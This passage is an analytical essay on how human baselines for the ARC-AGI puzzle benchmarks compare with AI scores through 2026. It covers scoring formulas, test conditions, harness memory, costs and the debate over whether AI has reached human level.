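ARC Prize hasn't published an average RHAE for its participants. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) points out that the released files don't show which plays came from the same person, so nobody can use them to calculate individual scores for the whole public set. In any case, participants tried only about nine games per session.

The released table does give an upper limit on the average score across plays. Someone who completes *k* of a game's *n* levels can score at most *k*(*k* + 1)/[*n*(*n* + 1)], no matter how few actions they take. A player who completes six of eight levels, for example, can score at most 42/72, or 58%. ARC Prize lists the levels completed in the ten best plays of each game. Averaging within each game and then across the 25 games gives a limit of 59% if the remaining plays completed no levels, and 64% if they got as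 far as the table allows.

The average play on the public games therefore scored no more than 64%, even if every completed level earned full marks. The true figure must be lower, since many players took more actions than the human count. If half of the completed levels earned full marks and the other half took 50% more actions than the human count, completed levels would average 72%, and the average play would score about 42% to 46%. This split is only a guess, but scoring the released replays would give the real numbers.

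Other evidence points to a similar range. momom2, a LessWrong user, estimated average human performance at 40% to 80% from the graphs in the ARC-AGI-3 paper, with help from the AI model Claude. The top of that range is too high for the public games. Lehmann and colleagues ranked AI systems against the human plays of each game, first by levels completed and then by actions. A system with an RHAE of 38% did better than about 40% of human plays, one with 44% did better than about 53%, and one with 50% did better than about 58%. The median human play thus seems to correspond to a score in the low forties, but this is a rough guide because an AI system may do very well on some games and fail others completely.

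These figures are for the public games. The average tester would probably score lower on the hidden ones, which are harder. Completion rates for the hidden games would show how much lower, and ARC Prize could publish them without revealing how the games work.

### Is the scoring unfair to AI?

momom2 called the launch comparison, in which people solved 100% and AI scored below 1%, "basically p-hacking", a term for analysing data in whatever way gives the desired result. The complaint is partly right. The 100% is a panel score, while the AI figure is an RHAE, which also depends on efficiency. The Decoder likewise warned its readers that people and machines weren't on the same scale.

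Scoring people and AI systems on the same scale would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. An average tester score of around 45% on the public games would still be far above the AI scores of March 2026, even allowing for harder hidden games. The comparison is flawed because it uses two different measures, but p-hacking usually involves hiding the choices that produced a result, and ARC Prize published its selection rule and formula.

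momom2 also objected that squaring punishes below-human performance for no reason and turns the score into something close to a test of whether an AI matches the best human. ARC Prize's paper does give a reason, which is to separate systems that play nearly as efficiently as people from those that are much slower. And the score isn't close to all-or-nothing, since taking 50% more actions than the human count still earns 44% for a level. The part about the best human fits the original rules better than the current ones, because the human count now comes from the middle of the finishers.

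Squaring the action ratio makes low scores hard to interpret. An AI that completes every level with ten times as many actions as the human count scores 1%. One that matches the human count on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores between about 5% and 14% on each public game. A system that understands only a game's opening can therefore outscore one that eventually works out the whole game. Reporting the number of completed levels next to the RHAE would distinguish the two.

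The caps also hide the difference between a system that plays slightly better than the human count and one that plays far better. Lehmann and colleagues report two AI runs that both scored 100% on the public games, though one used 45% as many actions as the human counts and the other 39%. ARC Prize uses the cap because a single lucky shortcut could otherwise distort a game's score. If a person needs 20 actions and an AI finds a way to finish in two, the uncapped ratio would be 10, or 100 after squaring. Researchers can keep the cap and still show the difference by also reporting total actions, as *VISTA* does.

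## Whether people and AI systems take the same test

Human and AI scores can come from quite different tests even when they are calculated with the same formula. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use exactly the same procedure for people and AI systems, so that neither benefits from extra information or strategy. But people and models still differ in how they see the puzzles, what they learn about their mistakes, how hard they try, how much they have practised and how much they remember.

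### Coloured squares and rows of digits

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, people see a picture of each grid, while models usually receive rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the format affects three reasoning models. They used the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles, and counted only first attempts.

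| Test-taker | Grids as digits | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

The model o3 scored slightly higher than people when it was given the tasks as digits, but 67 points lower than people when it was given the images that they see. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may be better at reading images.

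Much of the drop came from poor visual perception rather than poor reasoning. The models often misjudged grid sizes and sometimes described the right rule but drew the wrong answer. When o3 worked from images with Python, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Giving models the grids as digits is therefore reasonable if the aim is to compare reasoning.

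However, digits can also give models information that people don't have. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least common numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This produced the right answer, but only because the digits assigned to the colours happened to be in a convenient order. A person who sees colours instead of digits has no reason to rank them.

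Nobody has tested how people do when the puzzles are shown as digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might then take the same shortcuts. They would probably also score lower overall, because a shape that stands out in a coloured picture is hard to spot among hundreds of digits.

People and models also produce their answers differently. LeGris and colleagues gave their online workers an editor that could fill an area with one colour, copy and paste part of the grid, or undo a step. Models have to write out every cell, and ARC Prize doesn't normally let them run code. ARC Prize argues that the editor's tools only make it easier to enter an answer, not to find the rule. That seems right, although copying a grid instead of rebuilding it presumably prevents some mistakes. Not being able to run code probably doesn't lower models' scores much when they work with digits, since all three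 models in the ConceptARC experiment scored slightly lower on the digit version when they could use Python.

On ARC-AGI-3, people watch a picture and press buttons or click, while models receive each 64-by-64 frame as text and click on a cell by giving its two coordinates. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this format isn't what limits models, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it better supporting software. The result shows that a model can play well through a text interface, but the format could still make it use extra moves.

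### Knowing that an answer is wrong

In the study by LeGris and colleagues, workers learned after each attempt whether their answer was right. Under ARC Prize's rules, an AI system submits two answers and gets no feedback on the first before giving the second.

This feedback helped people, but it added at most about 12 points to their average two-attempt score on the public evaluation set. That is how much the second attempt raised the average, and feedback can't affect a first attempt. The true effect is smaller if people would sometimes have changed a wrong answer without being told it was wrong, for example because they had thought of two possible rules.

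The second attempt helped the two AI systems in the study less than it helped people, which LeGris and colleagues interpreted as evidence that people are better at correcting themselves. But Greenblatt's system, the stronger of the two, chose its answers by a vote among its programs, so it had no chance to react to a mistake. A fairer test of self-correction would be to tell a model that its first answer was wrong and ask for another.

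The difference largely disappears on ARC-AGI-3, where people and models both see the result of every action.

### Effort and when to stop

The ARC-AGI-1 study paid online workers a flat rate, which gave them little reason to persist. This probably favours AI in the comparison, but nobody has measured by how much. Measuring it would require giving similar people the same puzzles for different pay.

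Researchers can change a model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the same supporting software. A model's headline score usually comes from its best setting, while a human average includes both people who tried hard and people who didn't.

ARC Prize excluded some low-effort sessions from its ARC-AGI-3 data, which makes the human results look better, though probably not by much if it excluded only a few.

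The stopping rules also favour people on ARC-AGI-3. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it uses five times the human action count on a level, while people could take any number of actions within the time limit. ARC Prize expects the cutoff to make almost no difference, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to do well on the later levels, which carry more weight.

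### Practice

Most human testers had never seen an ARC puzzle, and the little practice they got during a session doesn't seem to have helped.

Models have often had much more practice than people. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that OpenAI trained the early version of o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. This was within the rules, since ARC Prize publishes that set to teach the basic concepts, but o3 had seen many solved examples in the test's format, while a typical online worker had seen one practice puzzle.

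ARC Prize believes that later models had far more. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this without access to any hidden tasks:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles.

A hidden task might then closely resemble one the model was trained on. ARC Prize thinks something like this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

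As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think on an ARC-AGI-2 task. The model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, because a guess among ten colours would get both right about once in 90 tries. It is much weaker evidence that the model practised on millions of puzzles, since the colour code appears in public files and the model could have learned it from ordinary web text.

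Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this familiarity. They replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks with an arbitrary symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, left the puzzles otherwise unchanged, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They concluded that the model had become too reliant on the usual digits. Symbols such as "&" and "#" may instead be harder for a model to work with because they have other uses in text and code. Repeating the swap on number puzzles unrelated to ARC would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also can't detect the benefit of having practised similar rules, because that benefit might carry over to any set of symbols.

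By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a person who gets the same score as a model trained on a million similar puzzles has shown more intelligence than the model.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that past experience can give people an advantage unrelated to the ability a researcher wants to compare. For example, someone who has played video games will expect an ARC-AGI-3 game to have obstacles, goals and controls that move things. ARC Prize tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but it can't remove those general expectations. Models' training data also includes a great deal of text about games, so it isn't clear whether people or models benefit more.

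### Remembering the game

The largest measured difference on ARC-AGI-3 involves memory. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can still see from earlier turns.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two problems with the harness ARC Prize was using. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

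That limit is small for these games. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so only about 42 frames would fit even at one character per cell. In 15 of the public games, the human action counts average about 680 per game.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two changes, so their individual effects aren't known.

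It also estimated from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. By that estimate, the two settings narrowed the model's gap with the average tester from about 35 points to 10.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory features, including retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games differ greatly between the two harnesses.

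| Effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory makes the most difference at medium effort, where it adds 60 points, compared with 36 at maximum effort. A model that reasons more before each move may be better at working out the game again or at writing useful notes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, also needed the provider's memory features to reach 100%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

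### Which setup is more like a person?

OpenAI argues that the model should have the memory it was trained with and has in ordinary use. Without its earlier reasoning, it has to interpret the game from scratch at every move. Most people can remember what they have worked out during an attempt, since the median human attempt lasted only 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's original argument was about preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* likens a model without a special harness to a person entering the testing centre for the first time, with no coaching or outside tools. It warns that a harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to solve the games, in which case the score partly measures the designers' intelligence.

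ARC Prize had evidence for this concern. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. With the Duke University harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on another, bp35. People also find bp35 hard, but the contrast shows how unevenly a specialised harness can help.

The two arguments are compatible because a model can have a good memory without any coaching. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about ARC-AGI-3, and developers use them for many other purposes. Noqta, a company blog, reports that Chollet objects to harnesses built to solve the benchmark but allows general settings that are available to every customer.

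Testing a model with the Provider Adapter is therefore closer to testing a person who remembers the game. The match isn't exact, because a model can reread its earlier reasoning word for word until compaction shortens it, while people forget details and misremember. Using the Standard harness is more like testing someone who forgets their reasoning after every move and has to rely on notes. It is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize says that the two harnesses are used to answer different questions.

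### What a solved puzzle costs

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence. A program that tries every possible answer could eventually solve any grid task, but it would be enormously expensive to run.

ARC Prize reports that human testing cost $17 per task on ARC-AGI-2 but thinks $2 to $5 would be enough. It doesn't explain that range, but the range is plausible because MTurk workers on ARC-AGI-1 were paid $2 per task, or about $3 for each task they solved.

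The $17 seems to be the cost per solved task. In an average ARC-AGI-2 session, people tried about 20 tasks and solved about 12. The attendance fee and bonuses come to between $14 and $17 per task solved, or $9 to $11 per task tried.

AI costs, by contrast, are per task attempted. The early version of o3 cost $200 per task and solved about 4% of them, so each solution cost about $5,000. GPT-5.2 later cost $1.90 per task, slightly below ARC Prize's cost range for people. If a model at that price solves half the tasks, each solution costs $3.80, which is within that range.

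The prices also measure different things. The human figure includes the cost of persuading people to travel to a test centre for a 90-minute session. The AI figure is the retail price of using the model, which may be more or less than the company spends to run it. Neither includes the cost of training the model or educating the person.

People were still much cheaper on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. Its best Standard run cost $26,098, or $475 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $130 per session plus $5 for each game they finished, and they tried about nine games per session. If they finished 45% of those games, as they did with the public ones, people cost about $16 per game tried and $36 per game finished. The Provider Adapter run cost around nine times as much per finished game, assuming the model finished nearly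 all of them.

### Same score, different method

Two test-takers with the same score may have solved different puzzles, or the same puzzles in different ways. LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers on ARC-AGI-1 with those of two AI systems from 2024.

| Errors on the public evaluation set | People | GPT-4o system | Claude 3.5 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong height or width, as a share of wrong answers | 26.5% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
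| Copies of a grid shown in the task, as a share of wrong answers | 9.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Average share of cells wrong, when the size was right | 19% | 19% | 19% |

People were more likely to get the grid's size wrong or to submit a copy of a grid they had been shown. Some of those copies may have come from workers who had given up, since copying the input takes only one click.

When the output grid was the right size, people and machines got about the same share of cells wrong, but often different cells. A human error and a machine error on the same task differed in about 25% of cells on average. LeGris and colleagues took this as a clear sign that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes, but they don't report how much two people's errors differ. If that figure is also about 25%, a machine's errors differ from a person's no more than another person's would.

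Beger and colleagues also examined correct answers by asking for the rule behind each one. They classed each rule as the one the puzzle designer intended, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. About 27% of o3's correct answers on the digit version came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about 27% for Gemini and 19% for Claude, compared with 7% for people.

The share of people's correct answers that relied on unintended rules is uncertain. The researchers couldn't classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct answers, often because the explanation was missing or unclear. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 could be well below 20 points.

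A stated rule might also differ from the method a model really used. The researchers found that the answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. But the method varied between runs. When each model repeated 48 of the puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the puzzles.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also show similar errors and uncertainty. ARC Prize's comparisons are about human-level performance, so a system that used an unintended rule would still count as long as the rule worked.

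Claude's rule about sorting numbers would probably fail if someone changed the colours, while "take the middle one" would not. One way to check whether a rule keeps working is to test it on many inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each. The best openly available model they tried solved 63.5% of the individual inputs but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

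If the model had found the right rule for 63.5% of the puzzles and applied it without error, it would have solved all ten inputs on 63.5% of them. It solved all ten less often than that, so it must often have had a rule that worked only some of the time or made mistakes applying a good one. People would lose points for mistakes too. Someone who understands every rule but makes a mistake on one input in 20 would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test people, so the size of any human advantage is unknown.

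### How the human studies measure up

Researchers have published standards for human baselines, though not specifically for puzzle tests. Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and machines matching problems, allowing for differences in their abilities, and following normal practice in psychology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, evaluators should describe the participants and test conditions, and report any differences between the human and AI tests.

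In the ARC studies, people and models get the same puzzles, so the problems are well matched. The studies also tested many more people than some of those Cowley and colleagues criticise, one of which tested a single person and claimed that a program had outperformed humans. The "Stem Grad" score of 98% has a similar weakness, since it appears to come from one person.

LeGris and colleagues come closest to meeting the standards. They describe their recruitment, the participants' ages, the instructions, the pay and the dropouts, and they show how much individual scores varied. Their test differed from the AI test mainly in giving participants a third attempt and feedback, and they report both differences.

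ARC Prize's own studies report the number of participants, their professional backgrounds and their pay, but are weaker on the choice of summary score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for a justification when the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure used for the AI. The 100% human score for ARC-AGI-3 is neither, because it is a panel score, and showing that the games are solvable doesn't justify comparing it with an AI score. An average human score calculated with the formula used for AI scores, like OpenAI's estimate for the public games, would meet the standard.

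ARC Prize now has a panel of outside academics who review its general testing policy but do not check every result. The panel includes Todd Gureckis, who worked on the NYU studies of ARC-AGI-1, and Melanie Mitchell, who helped create ConceptARC.

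## Which human baselines AI has passed, and when

By December 2026, AI systems had scored above the published human averages on all three versions of ARC-AGI and above most stricter baselines. The main exceptions were the 100% panel score on ARC-AGI-2 and full marks on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

For each human baseline, the table gives the earliest known ARC Prize-verified AI score above it. All the AI scores come from semi-private sets. Where the human score is 100%, matching it counts as passing.

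| Human baseline | Human score | First AI system past it | Date | AI score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: average MTurk worker, two attempts | 60.2% | o3-preview | December 2024 | 75.7% | $200 per task |
| ARC-AGI-1: better of the two private-set testers | 98% | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 98.5% | model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2: average participant, low estimate | about 53% | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | about $30 per task |
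| ARC-AGI-2: average participant, likelier range | 60–66% | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 68.8% | model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2: highest published average | 75% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | about 85% | model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2: Chollet's "smart human" (a prediction) | over 95% | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | model alone |
| ARC-AGI-2: panel | 100% | none | – | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-3: average tester (OpenAI's estimate) | 48% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard harness |
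| ARC-AGI-3: panel, games finished | 100% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% (inferred) | Provider Adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3: median finisher's action counts | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | Provider Adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3: the same action counts | 100% | none | – | – | Standard harness |

### The grid puzzles

The table's scores for o3-preview and the average MTurk worker come from different puzzle sets, but o3-preview was also tested on the public evaluation set that the workers took. It scored 82.8%, nearly 23 points above their average. If every result missing from the human study had been a success, the gap would still be 17 points.

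*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that o3-preview cost $200 per task to score 75% and over $1,000 per task to score 88%. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, for 49 cents per task. The MTurk workers had received $2 per task, so by then a model was more accurate and cheaper than the average worker.

The 98% baseline is much weaker because it comes from one person. ARC Prize's *Results* dates Claude Fable 5's score of 98.5% to 9 June 2026, though another model may have matched the tester earlier. Claude Fable 5 led by only half a task, and on a different set of puzzles, so its score shows at most that it is about as good as that person.

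Ten of the entries that ARC Prize lists between June and November 2026, from three companies, scored exactly 98.5%, and no listed entry from that period scored higher. Each of the ten lost one and a half tasks' worth of credit on a set of 100 tasks. If they all lost it on the same tasks, those tasks may have ambiguous examples or a mistake in the answer key, and 98.5% may be the practical maximum.

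On ARC-AGI-2, the date when AI overtook the average person depends on which estimate of the average is right. The first system to pass the lowest estimate combined Gemini 3 Pro with software from the company Poetiq, which had the model check and revise its answers repeatedly. Chollet and colleagues report that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from 81 cents to $31 per task. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% the same month for $1.90 per task.

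If the true average is between 60% and 66%, neither system had passed it, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had done so by February 2026, with a score of 68.8% reported by The Decoder. Custom software built around an earlier model may have passed it sooner. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% the same month, according to Google (2026), which took the result from ARC Prize's verified scores on the semi-private set.

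GPT-6 scored 95.0% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November. The second score is just above the one Chollet predicted for a smart human, but nobody has measured how such a person would do. GPT-6.2 Astra missed about five of the 120 tasks, so it fell short of the panel score.

Systems that run offline on limited hardware have also passed the human average. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private set, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal reports that four teams beat the 85% threshold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 for competition systems to run 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. If the same limit applied to Chen's system, it cost far less per task than the $2 to $5 that ARC Prize thinks people would need.

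In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had written that higher accuracy on these puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, but that matching human efficiency would take fundamental science and new ideas. The competition results cast doubt on the claim about efficiency, at least if efficiency means cost. Frieder attributes a score of 87.22% to many complementary choices rather than one breakthrough. These choices included removing parts of an open-source model and storing the rest at lower precision so it could run on four modest graphics cards.

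### The games

AI progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra passed the average tester in September.

OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public games. The hidden games are harder, so the average there is probably lower, and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is well above it. But the model needed to reason at length to score that high. At medium effort with the same harness, it scored 38.6%, which may be below the average person's score.

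ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness, but it must be the Provider Adapter, because a system with that result would score above 90% even if it failed all the other levels and those were final levels, which carry the most weight.

The adapter score also implies that GPT-6 Astra finished every hidden game, unless those games are much longer than the public ones. The longest public games have ten levels, and missing the last level of one lowers its score by 18 points. Averaged over 55 games, that is a loss of 0.33 points, but GPT-6 Astra lost only about 0.1. It therefore matched a human panel score, which no individual participant had the chance to do because each tried only about nine games.

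Whether AI has passed the highest human baseline also depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, with 81.2% according to Faisal, although the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November. Tufa Labs won the offline competition with 72.56%.

AI systems took five years to beat the average person on ARC-AGI-1. They took eight to eleven months on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the estimate of the human average, and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3.

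### From a higher score to "human level"

A score above a human baseline doesn't by itself put an AI system at human level. That conclusion needs further premises. For ARC-AGI-2, the argument is:

1. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, and the average participant scored about 66%.
2. The participants represent the people whom "human level" refers to.
3. The model and the participants took the test under matching conditions.
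4. The score measures the ability that "human level" refers to.
5. So GPT-6.2 Astra is at or above human level in that ability.

The scores in the first line are not seriously in dispute. Even if the human average were 75%, the model would be more than 20 points ahead.

### Do the participants represent the people meant?

The most serious doubt is that the human average may understate what people can do, because it reflects how they behaved in a paid 90-minute session. Some participants made careless mistakes, and some probably gave up on puzzles they could have solved. An AI system that beats this average may not outperform people who take their time and try their best.

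Slips and lack of effort by human participants are a more plausible explanation for a small AI lead than for a large one. The average participant failed 34% of the tasks and would have had to solve nearly nine-tenths of those to match GPT-6.2 Astra. Slips and lack of effort are unlikely to explain that many failures, because the puzzles often require several interacting rules. Poetiq's 54% was only one point above the lowest estimate of the human average, so a few careless mistakes could account for its whole lead.

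The average adult would probably trail the model by even more, because the participants had chosen to spend 90 minutes on puzzles.

These comparisons don't show whether AI has passed a capable specialist or an unusually clever person, because no one has published an individual's score on a full ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set.

### Did people and models take the same test?

On the grid puzzles, the difference in practice between people and models is the hardest to dismiss. Chollet and colleagues believe training on similar puzzles has helped models, but say they can't measure how much.

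When Beger and colleagues replaced the usual digits with other symbols, GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks fell by about a third. A pessimistic guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra would lose the same proportion, which would lower its score from 95.8% to about 62%, roughly level with the average participant. The real loss would probably be smaller, since unfamiliar symbols are likely to affect a model less if it solves nearly everything. But the experiment may also miss part of the benefit of practice.

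Practice doesn't affect the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra solves these puzzles better than most people do, just as a chess player who has studied for 20 years is still better than a beginner. But it matters for the claim that the model learns as efficiently as people, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is mostly about memory. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the supporting software. The two harnesses give very different scores, but the model scores above the estimated average tester with both. Rejecting the Provider Adapter therefore means giving up the claims that AI has matched the panel and the median finisher, but not the claim that it has passed the average tester. Rejecting it is also hard to justify if the goal is to match human conditions, because people remember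 their reasoning during a game.

### Does the score measure the ability in question?

ARC scores measure the ability to solve ARC puzzles, but people who cite them usually mean something broader, either the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems or general intelligence.

There is fairly good evidence that AI can reason about unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of new games and wrote them as logical statements in its own shorthand. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction a central hub was facing and the lengths of the mechanisms, then noted which control performed each operation. This looks much more like understanding a game than remembering one or using trial and error.

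Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, welcomed these symbolic models in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but called their robustness the key question. He expects GPT-6 Astra to do best where someone can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC-AGI can't settle whether he is right, because all its puzzles have a checkable answer or goal.

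General intelligence requires much more than passing these baselines. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of general intelligence. He doubts that any single test could measure all of it. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, similarly said in Scientific American that ARC-AGI-1 shows that a system can learn, but only within a narrow domain.

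Low scores on ARC-AGI have been used as evidence that AI lacks general intelligence. In April 2026, when models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize introduced its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If those scores were evidence, a high score should also be evidence that AI has general intelligence.

If failing a test counts as evidence against general intelligence, passing it should count as evidence for it, but the two results need not carry equal weight. Suppose every generally intelligent system would pass a test, along with half of all other AI systems. Failing would then prove that a system isn't generally intelligent, while passing would only double the odds that it is. ARC Prize can therefore consistently treat the old scores as strong evidence against AGI and the new ones as modest evidence for it. But it can no longer point to the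 ARC-AGI-3 human data as proof that AGI hasn't arrived.

### The average person, the best person or no easy tasks left

People who disagree about whether AI has reached human level often agree about the scores and disagree about which people it has to match.

Some people set the bar for AGI at the average person. TechSpot (2026) describes AGI as AI that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a human, which most readers would take to mean an ordinary human. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives 60% as the average human score on ARC-AGI-2. Compared with the average person, AI reached human level on the grid puzzles by February 2026 and on the games in September.

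However, a system could score 80%, well above the human average, and still fail some puzzles that almost everyone solves. Most people would hesitate to call its reasoning human-level.

A stricter comparison is with the best people or a whole panel. This makes sense if the question is whether AI can do everything people can do or replace an expert. LeGris and colleagues proposed their panel score as a long-term challenge on those grounds, and ARC Prize's first scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 used the second-best player. But a panel can outscore all its members, so a system may score below the panel and still outperform every individual. GPT-6.2 Astra may have done this on ARC-AGI-2, since no one is known to have scored 95.8% on a full evaluation set.

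ARC Prize doesn't set a pass mark. Under Chollet's December 2024 definition, AI hasn't reached AGI as long as anyone can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI", whatever it scores on existing tests.

This avoids the problem with averages, because a single kind of puzzle that people find easy and AI can't do is enough to show a gap. It also makes human results on individual tasks more useful than one overall percentage. ARC Prize could look up how many people solved each of the roughly five tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra failed on ARC-AGI-2. If nine people in ten solved them, a gap remains on the grid puzzles, but if only two in ten did, the tasks were never easy for ordinary people and the model's failures are weak evidence of a gap.

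Nobody can prove that the definition has been met, because a task that is easy for people and hard for AI could always remain undiscovered. The definition is also one-sided, since it ignores the many tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people. A defender can answer that ARC Prize wants to find out what AI still lacks, not to certify AGI. If skilled designers search for years and find no task that people can do easily and AI can't, that would be strong evidence even without a proof.

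ARC Prize's September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra uses a second definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a much higher standard than "regular humans" because it includes skills that only rare experts learn. It also requires efficient learning, so a model that needed a million practice puzzles to learn what a person picks up from three might solve every easy task and still not qualify as AGI.

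### What people concluded from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. TechSpot noted that Huang had already done so earlier in the year and that he has a financial interest in selling chips.

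The consultancy Forrester takes a middle position in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It divides AGI into four stages and thinks AI has entered the first, in which a system works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. It cites the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores as part of its case. But a system that is limited to one domain and needs supervision isn't general in Chollet's or Walsh's sense, so much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI.

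Information Age reported that ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". That is broadly consistent with what Chollet said in the spring, when, according to Semafor, he expected any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores to represent real progress towards AGI. But Semafor also reported that the foundation had said the test would serve as a warning when true AGI arrives. Readers who remember that could fairly feel that ARC Prize changed its criteria for AGI after the result, although its definition has allowed for new tests since 2024.

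### The next test

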